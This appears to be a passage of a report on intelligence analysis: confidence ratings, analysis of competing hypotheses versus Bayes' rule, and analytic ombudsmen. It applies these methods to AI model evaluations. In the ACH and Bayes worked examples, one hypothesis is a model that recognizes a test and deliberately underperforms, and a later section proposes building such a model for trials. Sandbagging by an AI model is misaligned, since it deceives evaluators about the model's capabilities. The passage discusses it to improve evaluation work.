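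The Department of Energy later switched to favoring a laboratory origin, with low confidence, because of new intelligence. In January 2025 the CIA, which had not previously taken a side, also favored a laboratory origin with low confidence. Fortune (2025) reported that the CIA's finding was not based on new intelligence, and explained that low confidence suggests evidence that is "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory".

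Those are three different problems. Collecting more evidence may fix a deficiency, while contradictory reports may call for a closer look at the sources. The public learned that the evidence was weak, but not which of these problems made it weak.

The public also did not learn how far apart the agencies were. An agency that put the chance of a laboratory origin at 52% and another that put it at 48% would appear on opposite sides, although they almost agreed. If the first agency had put it at 75%, the two would have disagreed substantially. News reports that counted the agencies on each side did not show which was the case.

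ODNI's next major report, in June 2023, left out the confidence levels. It disclosed that the Energy Department and the FBI had reached the same conclusion for "different reasons" but, as ProPublica pointed out, did not give those reasons. Readers needed them because agreement between two agencies supports a conclusion more strongly when they used separate evidence than when they relied on the same report.

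Memos that ODNI later released under a lawsuit reveal more about what could change the agencies' minds. *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article by Hart that favors the laboratory explanation, quotes an October 2023 memo, which said evidence that a Chinese laboratory had held the virus or a close relative "would be a significant factor" in favor of a laboratory origin. Yet the National Intelligence Council had written "No specific action planned" for the first two gaps on its list of missing information. The agencies therefore had little prospect of finding the evidence that could have moved their estimate a long way. A second memo, from January 2025, included a plan for an independent panel of outside experts, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*.

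The January memo also followed the one-sentence rule, giving the CIA's judgment in one sentence and "CIA has low confidence in this judgment" in another. Hart reports that the government blacked out the second sentence when it first released the memo. This probably misled nobody, because the CIA's low confidence was already public, but separate sentences make it easier to publish a judgment without its caveat.

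In May 2020, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory placed "equal weight" on three possible origins of the COVID-19 virus: a natural origin, the accidental release of a natural virus from a laboratory, and the accidental release of a modified one. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* describes the report, large parts of which remain secret. If "equal weight" meant equal probability, the analysts gave a laboratory accident a two-thirds chance. The chance would have been one half if they had listed only two possibilities, natural and laboratory. When a probability depends this much on how the possibilities are divided, readers need to know that there is little evidence behind it.

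### Splitting confidence into three

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, argue that a single rating hides three separate things:

- **Reliability of the available evidence:** how far the estimate rests on facts about this case, as opposed to what the analyst already believed.
- **Range of reasonable opinion:** how widely sensible, informed people could differ about the probability.
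- **Responsiveness to new information:** how far the estimate could move with the time and resources available.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already asks its authors to assess the quality of the evidence and the extent of agreement. A third part of confidence is how much further study would change an estimate. The three often go together, but not always. Climate scientists can have detailed simulations that still disagree about how far the sea will rise. An estimate of the chance of war between the United States and China by 2030 is largely speculation, and people will dispute it, but another month of study probably won't change it much.

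Each part matters to a different decision. When CIA officers told President Obama in autumn 2010 that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Pakistan, he asked them to find out more. By the following spring, they had run out of practical ways to do so. The evidence was still circumstantial, and senior officials still disagreed, with one putting the chance at 95% and another at 60%. But more waiting was unlikely to produce much new information, and it gave the people in the compound time to leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the reduced prospect of learning more was the deciding factor.

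In 2007 President Bush had to decide whether to strike a reactor in Syria. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, was virtually sure that the reactor was part of a weapons program, but he gave that judgment low confidence because he could not find the program's other parts. Bush decided not to strike. The reactor was years from producing material for a weapon, so the United States had time to keep watching.

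Hayden's briefing seems to pair near-certainty with low confidence, a combination that the National Intelligence University researchers call nonsensical. Whether it makes sense depends on which part of confidence is low. An analyst can be nearly certain with little evidence from the case itself, just as a doctor can be nearly certain that a patient does not have a very rare disease before running any tests. But an analyst who is nearly certain cannot also expect new information to change the estimate much, because today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the analyst might hold later. If it is 95% today, the chance that it will fall to 50% or below is at most 10%. Even if every other outcome brought complete certainty, the average would be 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 100% = 95%.

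Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that reliability matters as well as probability because governments have to justify the harm they do, much as a court cannot convict a defendant on a hunch that happens to be well calibrated. They accept that in standard decision theory only the probability should matter to someone who has to act now, as with the single toss.

### How officials respond to the three parts

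Friedman and Zeckhauser tested their idea on 223 national security professionals at the National War College, most of them American military officers. Each participant read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a possible terrorist plot. The researchers randomly varied the probability in each scenario by 15 percentage points. For example, the chance that the hostages were in a certain building was either 60% or 75%. They also varied how much reliable evidence the analysts had, whether the analysts disagreed, and whether further work could change their assessment. The participants then rated several statements on a seven-point scale.

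The table gives the average effect of each change, from the online supplement to *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant.

| What the analysts reported | Approve the action | Gather more information first | Hard to defend in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 15 points higher | +0.82 | −0.53 | −0.51 |
| Much reliable evidence instead of little | +0.25* | −0.28 | −0.46 |
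| Minimal disagreement instead of significant | +0.39 | −0.46 | −0.38 |
| Assessment unlikely to change | +0.27 | −0.59 | −0.14* |

Improving all three parts together raised support for acting by about 0.9 points, roughly as much as the extra 15 points of probability. The officials also used the parts sensibly. Their willingness to wait depended most on whether the assessment might change, while their view of whether the public would accept the decision depended most on the reliability of the evidence. Disagreement among the analysts made the officials more willing to wait only when further work was unlikely to change the assessment. When further work could change it, they wanted to wait whether or not the analysts disagreed.

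The experiment did not include a group that read "low confidence" or "high confidence", so it cannot show that three statements work better than one. The officials understood the distinctions well enough to act on them, but the scenarios had no right answers, so it is unknown whether the distinctions would improve their decisions.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated each of the three parts of their confidence from 1 to 5. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the differences followed a consistent pattern from question to question. So even untrained people can distinguish the parts.

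Friedman and Zeckhauser did not test whether the ratings correlated with accuracy, and the results give some reason to doubt that they did. The forecasts date from 30 June 2016, a week after the Brexit referendum. On average, people gave a 60% chance that Britain would formally leave the European Union by the end of that year, which it did not do until 2020, and a 64% chance that Hillary Clinton would become president. Both questions were among the four on which people rated their evidence most reliable. Two misses are weak evidence, but an agency that adopted the three parts should check them against later events. Responsiveness is the easiest to check, since an estimate that analysts called stable should not change much.

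### A short evaluation of a new model

An AI institute could use the three parts to report on a model it had little time to test. Suppose the institute gets five days with an unreleased model, which attempts a simulated attack on a company network ten times and succeeds twice. The testers use their standard software and spend only one day on elicitation. They then estimate a 60% chance that, within six months of release, someone will get the model to succeed in at least half of its attempts at the same test.

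A rating of "low confidence" would be fair but not very helpful. The institute can replace much of it with measured facts:

| Part | What the institute can measure | What it has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the evidence | 2 successes in 10 runs, five days of access, one day of elicitation, the budget for each run, and whether safeguards were on | How much the estimate relies on experience with earlier models |
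| Range of reasonable opinion | The probabilities that each tester wrote down before discussing them, say from 35% to 80% | Whether outside experts would differ more |
| Responsiveness to new information | How much the score rose after the day of elicitation, and how much earlier models' scores rose with longer testing | Whether this model will improve in the same way |

The first row is the easiest to fill. With 2 successes in 10, the usual 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 3% to 56%. This interval applies only to the model as the testers ran it. The second row can be filled in an hour with a spreadsheet, provided the testers answer before hearing one another's views.

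To judge an estimate's responsiveness, or how much further testing could change it, an institute needs records from earlier evaluations. If it has tested several models for a few days and then again for a month, it knows how much the scores usually rise. It should include that rise in its 60% estimate, because a reader who sees only "low confidence" cannot know that the error is likely to be in one direction. The remaining uncertainty is whether this model's scores will rise more or less than usual. If three more weeks of testing would move the estimate to either 30% or 90%, the testers should consider the two results equally likely, since they average 60%.

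The institute could then write:

> There is a 60% chance that, within six months of release, someone will get this model to complete our simulated attack in at least half of its attempts. The evidence is thin, with two successes in ten runs after one day of elicitation. Our testers' estimates ranged from 35% to 80%. Three more weeks of access could move our estimate as low as 30% or as high as 90%.

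An official who read this would know that it could be worth asking the company for three more weeks. If the range in the last sentence were 55% to 65%, the official would do better to decide now, even though the evidence would be just as thin.

Measured results are also easier to combine than confidence levels. In *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment*, Kantor, Egan and colleagues (2017) ask what an organization should conclude from two warnings of the same cyberattack, each with medium confidence. They found no clear answer, because the second warning might strengthen the first or might only show that neither sender was convinced. Officials would face the same problem if two AI institutes each reported "moderate confidence". If one institute instead reported 2 successes in 10 runs and the other 3 in 10 under the same conditions, officials could add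 these to get 5 in 20, which narrows the 95% confidence interval to between about 9% and 49%.

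## Structured analytic techniques

The rules on probability and confidence apply after analysts reach a judgment, while Section 1017 of the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* concerns how they reach it. The section gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to make a person or office responsible for ensuring that the agencies conduct "alternative analysis" of the information and conclusions in their products, and 270 days to report to the congressional intelligence committees on progress.

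The two-sentence section requires alternative analysis, which it says is commonly called "red-team analysis", only "as appropriate" and sets out no procedure for it. The agencies mostly turned to structured analytic techniques, written procedures that aim to expose and check an analyst's reasoning. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, trace them to Richards Heuer, Jack Davis and others, who had offered them to analysts as largely optional tricks of the trade. After the Iraq failure, the techniques became a staple of training. ICD 203's standard on alternatives gave analysts a further reason to use them.

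### The main techniques

- In a key assumptions check, analysts write down everything that must be true for their judgment to hold, then ask how sure they are of each item. In 2002 the list would have included "Iraq kept its old weapons".
- In devil's advocacy, one analyst builds the best case against the team's view, whether or not they believe it.
- A red team tries to reason as an adversary would, with the adversary's aims and knowledge. AI companies use the same term for people who attack a model to find its weaknesses.
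- In a premortem, the members of a team imagine that their judgment has turned out to be wrong, and each writes down how that happened.
- Analysts can agree on indicators, the observable signs that ICD 203 asks for, before any of them appear.
- In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), analysts rate each piece of evidence against each hypothesis in a matrix and favor the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

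Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is among the best known of these techniques and the one researchers have tested most. Unlike the others, it ends with a score that ranks the hypotheses, so researchers can measure its errors. A premortem, by contrast, can only give analysts something new to think about.

### ACH on a low test score

Suppose an AI institute tests whether an unreleased model can troubleshoot laboratory work with dangerous viruses. The model answers 20% of the questions correctly, far fewer than the testers expected. Mandel and his co-authors tested an eight-step version of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH).

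The testers start by listing mutually exclusive hypotheses that cover every possibility. After ruling out a marking error, they settle on three main explanations for the low score: the model lacks the capability, their elicitation was weak, or the model recognized the test and deliberately underperformed.

Next they list the evidence:

1. The model did well on a test of ordinary laboratory biology.
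2. It also did well on a second ordinary test, which the same people wrote in the same format.
3. Two more days of work on prompts and software barely raised the score on the virus test.
4. In some runs, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test.

In the third step, analysts rate how well each item fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). They work along the rows so that they consider every hypothesis before moving on to the next item.

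| Evidence | Lacks the capability | Weak elicitation | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Good score on an ordinary test | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2. Good score on a second ordinary test | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 3. Extra elicitation barely helped | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| 4. Reasoning mentioned a test | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Sum of the negative ratings** | **−2** | **−4** | **0** |

The testers gave the first two items −1 under "lacks the capability" because a model that is good at ordinary laboratory biology can usually do some of the dangerous kind. Weak elicitation should have lowered the ordinary scores too. A model that was holding back would probably keep doing so even with better prompts.

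The fourth step removes any evidence that fits all the hypotheses equally well. The testers would drop the low score here, since all three hypotheses explain it, but keep the four items in the table. In the fifth step they add up the negative ratings and ignore the positive ones. "Held back" has no negative ratings, so it ranks first, and weak elicitation ranks last.

The sixth step is to check whether the result depends on a few debatable ratings, and here it does. If the company had removed material on dangerous viruses from the model's training data, good scores on ordinary biology would be no evidence against "lacks the capability". That hypothesis's score would then rise to 0 and tie for first place.

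Finally, the testers report their conclusion and name indicators to watch for. One could be a jump in the score when the questions are disguised as a customer's everyday work. The report can only rank the hypotheses, because ACH produces no probabilities.

### The same case with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. For each hypothesis, the testers take a starting probability, called the prior, and multiply it by the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis were true. They then divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results add to 100%:

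P(hypothesis given evidence) = prior × P(evidence given hypothesis) / sum of these products for all hypotheses

Suppose the institute has kept records of earlier low scores that it later explained. In 65% of those cases the model lacked the capability, in 30% elicitation was weak, and in 5% the model was holding back. The figures below are also invented, but they fit the ratings in the matrix.

| | Lacks the capability | Weak elicitation | Held back |
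|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of item 1 | 40% | 30% | 80% |
| Chance of item 2, given item 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of item 3 | 90% | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of item 4 | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Product | 0.0702 | 0.0054 | 0.0192 |
| **Probability after the evidence** | **74%** | **6%** | **20%** |

The hypothesis that ranked first in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) now has a 20% probability, up from a prior of 5%. That is high enough to justify more testing before anyone calls the model safe, but the model probably just lacks the capability.

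Much of the difference comes from the second item. The two ordinary tests are so alike that anyone who knew the first result could have predicted the second, so the second adds no evidence. The matrix has no way to record this, and the testers counted the same objection twice. Making that mistake with Bayes' rule would raise the probability of "held back" from 20% to 34%. Also starting with equal probabilities for the three hypotheses, as a blank matrix in effect does, would raise it to 86%.

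ACH also discards most of the information about how strong the evidence is. Item 4 doubles the odds of "held back" against "lacks the capability", but it has no effect on the ACH totals because it doesn't count against any hypothesis. Since no rating can go below −2, two mild objections always weigh as much as one that is nearly decisive. Suppose that instead of item 3, the testers had trained the model on correct answers to similar questions, and that such training restores a hidden ability 99 times in 100. If the score still stayed low, "held back" would get a −2 under ACH and tie with "lacks the capability", whereas under Bayes' rule the probability of "held back" would drop below 1%.

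Mandel and colleagues give a starker example with five pieces of evidence. One hypothesis has four items strongly in its favor and one strongly against it. Another has one item weakly for it, one weakly against it and three that are neutral. ACH ranks the second higher, even though it has almost no support. The rule tends to favor vague hypotheses, and "the model was holding back" may be one, since almost any behavior fits it.

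Testers could fairly object that nobody knows the prior for "held back". Someone who started at 25%, with 50% for "lacks the capability" and 25% for weak elicitation, would end up at 62% rather than 20%. But writing down the figures lets two testers who disagree see that they differ about how often models hold back, not about what this test showed.

### The trials of ACH

A 2009 US government manual calls ACH "a highly effective technique" for large amounts of data, but Mandel and colleagues point out that the manual cites no evidence for this. A 2016 RAND Corporation review found that the intelligence agencies did not systematically evaluate their structured techniques, even though analysts were using them more.

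The most direct test of ACH so far used 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. Mandel and colleagues reported the analysts' accuracy, and *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes how they worked in the same experiment. The researchers randomly chose 25 analysts to learn ACH in a half-day session and then use it on a task. The other 25 could do the task however they liked and learned ACH afterwards.

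The analysts read about a captured man from an invented region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They were told how common each of 12 features, such as speaking a certain language, was in each tribe, and which ones the man had. They then had to give the probability that he belonged to each tribe. If one treats the features as independent, Bayes' rule gives 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

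ACH did not help. Nine of the 25 analysts who used it picked the right tribe, as did eight of the 24 others who reached a conclusion. The ACH group's probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the others. That difference could be due to chance, but its 95% interval runs from 2 points in favor of ACH to 11 points against, so any benefit on this task was probably small. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% among the others.

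Dhami and colleagues' results suggest one reason. Only 3 of the 25 ACH users took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 who didn't use ACH. The sizes were the priors in this problem, and ACH's eight steps don't include using priors.

Most of the ACH users did not follow the method they had just learned. Only five counted the inconsistent evidence alone, while 19 weighed both consistent and inconsistent evidence, which was probably wiser. The experiment therefore tested ACH as newly trained analysts practice it. British Defence Intelligence's handbook also changes the method, though it still calls it ACH. Analysts score how likely each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis and then add up all the scores, which can rank the hypotheses differently.

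The ACH group did better only at rating how useful each feature was for identifying the tribe. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, against 0.17 for the other analysts, but this did not improve their probabilities. The ACH users seem to have learned which evidence mattered but failed to apply that knowledge when they combined the evidence.

Defenders of ACH could say that the task was unfair to it, because real intelligence problems rarely come with exact percentages. Both papers argue that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on one with unclear evidence. That isn't certain, because a matrix might help someone with a hundred contradictory reports more than someone with a simple table. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, therefore tried a task with less precise evidence.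 They asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, to judge whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The evidence used words such as "likely" and came from informants of varying reliability.

The task had no correct answer, so the researchers checked whether people's judgments were consistent with one another and with their own reading of the evidence. ACH gave no advantage. People in both groups changed their minds too little in response to the evidence and gave different answers to equivalent cases. ACH users also gave weight to evidence that was worthless by their own account.

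Double counting also occurred in a third experiment, reported in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020). Participants judged the probabilities of three hypotheses before and after using ACH. According to Karvetski and Mandel, two of the clues were perfectly correlated, so the second was redundant, but ACH users tended to rate them as independent. When the researchers made the overlap more obvious, participants ignored it even more. ACH made the probabilities less coherent and no more accurate.

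The same experiment suggests that replacing ACH with Bayes' rule would not by itself improve judgments. Participants who followed a step-by-step procedure for applying the rule were no more accurate either. The rule gives the right answer only if people put sensible numbers into it.

Heuer designed ACH mainly to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports what one already believes. In a 2019 test using an intelligence scenario, Whitesmith found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. In a 2008 experiment by Lehner and colleagues, ACH reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of analysis but not among those with some, partly because the second group was less biased to begin with. That experiment had only 24 participants, in four groups, so neither of its findings is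 secure.

In a 2017 review of 12 core techniques, Coulthart concluded that ACH was "found to be effective and had a highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues reject this, because the studies available then were small, often lacked a proper comparison group, and hardly ever measured accuracy. Later experiments mostly support them, but Mandel is an author of nearly all of those experiments, and of the ones described here, only Whitesmith's was done without him. More trials by other researchers would strengthen the case against ACH.

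In a 2018 critique, Chang and colleagues, including Mandel, extended the argument to structured techniques in general. They pointed out that many biases have an opposite, so a technique that reduces overconfidence can leave analysts underconfident, and nobody checks for this. They also doubted that splitting a problem into many small judgments makes the result more reliable, since each judgment can introduce error. The tribe problem required 48 ratings. Dhami and colleagues found that one of the 25 ACH users applied the scoring rule consistently, compared with four of the nine other analysts whose consistency they could determine.

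### Transparency and teamwork

Supporters of structured techniques often reply that the techniques have aims besides accuracy. A matrix shows a colleague or manager how an analyst reached a conclusion. Heuer argued that it also helps a team understand its differences of opinion, makes them less personal and structures the discussion. These are reasonable hopes, and they fit ICD 203, whose standards are mostly about showing reasoning.

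The evidence for transparency is mixed. A small pilot study in RAND's review found that intelligence reports using structured techniques generally covered a broader range of possible outcomes than those that did not. That would help a reader, though the analysts who chose to use the techniques may have been more thorough anyway. In the British experiment, however, nine of the 25 ACH users reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix, which made the matrix a poor record of how they thought. The other analysts whose reasoning the researchers could follow all reached conclusions consistent with that reasoning.

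There is almost no evidence on how well these techniques work in teams. Dhami and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment in which nine groups of three students used a team version of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). All the groups showed confirmation bias, and it was stronger in groups whose members had similar beliefs. Because every group used ACH, the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without it, but it does suggest that the choice of team members matters.

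Analysts who want transparency may also have better options than ACH. Murukannaiah and colleagues gave 20 students either ACH software or a version that also prompted them to state their premises and answer critical questions about their argument. The students with the second version made more of their assumptions explicit, and others could reproduce their reasoning more easily. The study did not establish whether their conclusions were more accurate.

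### Averaging several analysts

Mandel and colleagues also tried using arithmetic to improve the analysts' answers after collecting them. They first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add to 100%. For example, if an analyst's answers were 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add to 120%, they would subtract 5 points from each. This reduced the average error across all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15. They then averaged the 50 sets of adjusted answers, and the error fell to 9 points, 61% below the original. Averaging the answers of as few as three analysts gave much of the benefit.

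These gains are smaller than they look. Someone who knew nothing and answered 25% for every tribe would have been off by only 13.5 points, less than the typical analyst even after the adjustment. Averaging also reduces the error of random answers, because it pulls extreme answers toward the middle, and the researchers found this reduction to be about as large as the analysts'.

Still, the average of all 50 analysts' answers beat the know-nothing answer. Averages also ranked the tribes more accurately as the researchers included more analysts, which did not happen with random answers. The analysts knew something about the problem, but their individual errors hid it.

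Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) seems to reduce the benefit of averaging people's judgments. In Karvetski and colleagues' experiment, averaged judgments were more accurate before people used ACH than after, and the difference grew with group size. One possible reason is that ACH leads people to make the same mistakes, such as double counting, which averaging does not remove.

The American agencies have tried averaging analysts' forecasts on real questions through a classified prediction market, where analysts can see the combined forecast as they make their own. A 2018 study found that the market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than conventional analysis of the same questions. Mandel (2019), who generally favors averaging, thinks readers should be "somewhat skeptical" of that result and of the idea that the wisdom of the crowd explains it.

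### Techniques an AI institute has grounds to use

Averaging has the best evidence behind it and costs very little. In the case of the low score, three testers could each write down probabilities for the three hypotheses before they discuss them:

| | Lacks the capability | Weak elicitation | Held back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester A | 70% | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| Tester B | 60% | 20% | 50% | 130% |
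| Tester B, adjusted | 46% | 15% | 38% | 100% |
| Tester C | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| **Average of A, B (adjusted) and C** | **65%** | **12%** | **23%** | **100%** |

Tester B's figures are divided by 1.3, which is simpler than subtracting and worked slightly better in the British experiment. The institute should also publish the spread, which for "held back" runs from 10% to nearly 40%. All three testers used the same software and probably discuss their work with each other, so at least one estimate should come from outside the team.

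The institute could keep the matrix but drop the scoring. Listing the hypotheses takes a few minutes, and rating the evidence against each one seems to help people see which evidence matters. That is more useful to an AI institute than to most intelligence analysts, because the institute can collect the evidence it lacks. With only the four items above, the testers would see that nothing in the matrix counts against the "held back" hypothesis, and that they should next run an experiment that could produce such evidence, such as training the model on correct answers.

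No comparable trial has tested the key assumptions check. It is worth doing because ICD 203 calls for analysts to state the assumptions their argument depends on, and because the important assumptions in a capability evaluation are easy to name. For example, testers assume that their prompts drew out most of what the model can do and that their questions measure the skill they are worried about. Both this check and indicators make a report clearer, but nobody has shown that either makes one more accurate.

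Some evidence suggests that a simpler exercise can reduce confirmation bias. Dhami and colleagues cite 1984 work by Lord, Lepper and Preston, who asked people to imagine how they would have reacted if a piece of evidence had pointed the other way. This made people less inclined to dismiss evidence they disliked. Testers who are relieved by a low score could ask themselves what they would have done with a high one. If they would have checked a high score for marking errors and faulty software, they should check the low score too.

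Training in probability is also promising. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts sets of problems before and after a brief lesson on how to lay out the information. The share who consistently chose the option they had rated more probable rose from 53% to 83%. The second test came immediately after the lesson, so it is unclear how long the improvement lasts. Given how little the step-by-step version of Bayes' rule achieved in the 2020 experiment, an institute should treat such training as a way to avoid elementary mistakes.

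The case for requiring devil's advocacy, red teams or premortems is much weaker. They may well work, and a premortem takes only an hour, but the agencies adopted them because they sounded sensible. Mandel and Tetlock's *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018) criticizes the belief that using a technique must be better than nothing, and calls for rigorous testing in experiments and in everyday work.

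An AI institute could run such trials more easily than an intelligence agency, which may wait years to learn the truth about a foreign weapons program, or never learn it. The institute can train a model with a known capability to fail a test for it, then mix that model with some that lack the capability and others that testers have prompted badly. It can give the same models to several teams, some using a matrix, some a premortem and some no technique, and count how often each team correctly explains why a model failed.

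## Ombudsmen and protection from political pressure

An analyst can follow every standard and technique and still have a manager who wants a different answer. Some analysts may also suspect that they will lose their jobs for giving an honest answer. In 2004 Congress tried to help them by creating an official, now known as the analytic ombudsman, to whom they could bring such problems.

### The two offices

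Section 1020 of the 2004 act gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to choose an ombudsman within ODNI. According to the U.S. Code, the ombudsman can counsel analysts, arbitrate disputes, make recommendations and, where appropriate, open inquiries into "real or perceived" problems of politicization, bias or poor method. An analyst can therefore come forward with only a suspicion. But the section covers only analysts who work in ODNI, and it gives the ombudsman no power to demand documents and no protection from dismissal.

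Under ICD 203, analysts from other agencies can take complaints to the ODNI ombudsman once they have tried their own agency's procedure, or if they believe it would not keep the matter confidential. The ombudsman is also the Director's main adviser on objectivity and leads a network of ombudsmen across the agencies. ODNI requires the ombudsman to operate independently, but also to report to the deputy director who oversees the grading of products and serves under the Director. A complaint about the Director's staff therefore requires the ombudsman to investigate people close to their own boss. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst who worked on the National Security Council staff under Presidents Biden and Trump, calls this "a complaint box held by the perpetrator" in *What They Want to Hear* (2026).

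The CIA has its own ombudsman, whose duties Congress wrote into law in December 2020. Under the U.S. Code's *Office of the Ombudsman for Analytic Objectivity*, the ombudsman must investigate each complaint about analysis, decide whether it involved politicization, bias or a lack of objectivity, and recommend a remedy. The ombudsman also surveys CIA staff every year and monitors subjects where the risk of politicization is high, to make sure that any change in the agency's view came from proper analysis. The congressional intelligence committees receive the survey results and a summary of the complaints each year. However, under the same section, the CIA Director appoints the ombudsman, who must be a current or former senior CIA staff member.

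### One complaint from start to finish

Suppose a CIA analyst writes that a foreign government is "unlikely" to be directing a criminal gang. After a call from a White House official, her manager changes the word to "likely" without any new evidence.

The analyst takes the two drafts to the CIA's ombudsman, who asks the manager why "unlikely" was changed. The manager may have a good answer, such as a report from a source that the analyst is not cleared to know about. If not, the ombudsman can decide that the change was political, write down the facts, and recommend that the agency restore "unlikely" and tell the report's readers. If the analyst had feared that the CIA would not keep her complaint confidential, she could have gone to ODNI's ombudsman, who can open a similar inquiry but does not have to reach a formal decision. In either case, if only three people worked on the draft, the manager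 will probably guess who complained.

The agency can ignore the recommendation. Neither ombudsman can change the judgment, publish the findings at will, or stop the manager from dismissing the analyst or the Director from revoking the security clearance she needs to do her job. The intelligence committees will learn of the complaint from the yearly summary and might then hold a hearing, but by then the White House may have acted on the judgment of "likely".

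Curlee would call this case direct manipulation, which is the form of politicization that leaves the most evidence. She describes three others, and an ombudsman can do less about each of them:

- Leaders can make the answer they want obvious through the questions they ask and the people they listen to. Nobody gives an order, so an analyst may have nothing definite to complain about.
- Officials can leave the analysis alone and quote whichever raw reports suit them, as some in the Pentagon did before the Iraq war. An ombudsman for analysts has no authority over those officials.
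- Officials can punish analysts for unwelcome conclusions. An ombudsman can object, but only after the damage is done.

Even direct manipulation may go unreported. Curlee recalls that in Baghdad in March 2005 a general sat down at her laptop, deleted a graph that showed attacks rising, and told her to print the rest, which she did. Other analysts may censor themselves by leaving out such a graph before anyone asks, which produces no altered draft and usually no complaint. For a study described in The Intercept (2024), the RAND Corporation interviewed nearly a dozen current and former intelligence officials and policymakers. The study found that the agencies tend to introduce bias through self-censorship and tilt their reports toward what presidents of either party want.

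### The 2020 election

ODNI's ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, received a much larger complaint about how the agencies had handled Russian and Chinese attempts to influence the 2020 election. In January 2021 he responded to complaints from inside the agencies with a 14-page report to the Senate Intelligence Committee, according to the Washington Examiner's *Intelligence analysts downplayed Chinese election influence to avoid supporting Trump policies*.

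In a passage that FAS, a science policy group, has posted, Zulauf wrote that analysts working on China seemed reluctant to bring their findings forward because they disagreed with the Trump administration's policies. He concluded that this would violate the standard on independence from political considerations. Analysts working on Russia, by contrast, believed they had clear evidence of Russian activity, but said that managers delayed it or did not want to take it to officials who would receive it badly. Zulauf considered this at least a breach of the standard on timeliness.

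Zulauf also reported that John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, had insisted on adding material about China to a published assessment. DCReport's *Internal Intelligence Community Report Names Grenell and Ratcliffe* quotes Zulauf as writing that analysts felt the result was "an outrageous misrepresentation of their analysis". Ratcliffe cited Zulauf's findings as evidence that more than one analyst held the minority view on China. According to The Washington Times (2021), he argued that analysts of different countries were using different words for the same kind of hostile act. Analysts working on Russia and China defined "influence" and "interference" differently. Shared definitions would have made it easier to see how much of the disagreement was about vocabulary rather than China.

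The report gave each political side something to quote, which is a reason to think Zulauf was fair. His evidence about motives was weaker, because he introduced the China analysts' reasons with the words "saying in effect" and so was summarizing what he took them to mean. In March 2026, AllSides' *US intel hid Chinese 2020 election meddling from Trump* (2026) carried a report of previously unpublished comments from the inquiry, in which analysts objected to "that vulgarian in the Oval Office" using their work. The remark supports Zulauf's finding, but its publication will make some analysts more careful about what they tell an ombudsman in confidence.

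### The Russia and Venezuela assessments

In July 2025 Ratcliffe, by then the CIA's director, released an internal review of how the agencies had concluded that Russia interfered in the 2016 election to help Trump. Curlee, a strong critic of Ratcliffe, accepts that the review found real problems. The analysts had worked on a compressed schedule, and too few people had access to the intelligence. The final assessment also included the Steele dossier, an unverified collection of claims about Trump and Russia, despite objections from senior analysts.

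Ratcliffe said that the agency heads at the time had "created a politically charged environment". Wiggins (2025) notes that the assessment's principal author, now retired, denies that anyone above him interfered with the findings on Russia. Brian O'Neill, a retired senior CIA officer, writes in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* that the review affirmed strong adherence to tradecraft and did not reject the finding of Russian interference. The Maxwell School's *Taylor Talks to AP About CIA Report* (2025) adds that the review did not address the substantial evidence for that finding, including the work of a bipartisan Senate committee.

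A bad source undermines a judgment only as far as the judgment depends on it. The claim about Iraq's mobile laboratories depended heavily on Curveball and could not stand once he was discredited, but the finding on Russia had much other support. Including the dossier may therefore have been a serious lapse of method without making the conclusion wrong.

The Venezuela dispute began in January 2025, when the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government was directing the gang Tren de Aragua. The administration wanted to deport Venezuelans under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which applies to an invasion by a foreign government. Curlee, who passed on the request, writes that the council concluded the government was not directing the gang. After the finding leaked, the acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, asked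 the analysts to "rethink" it.

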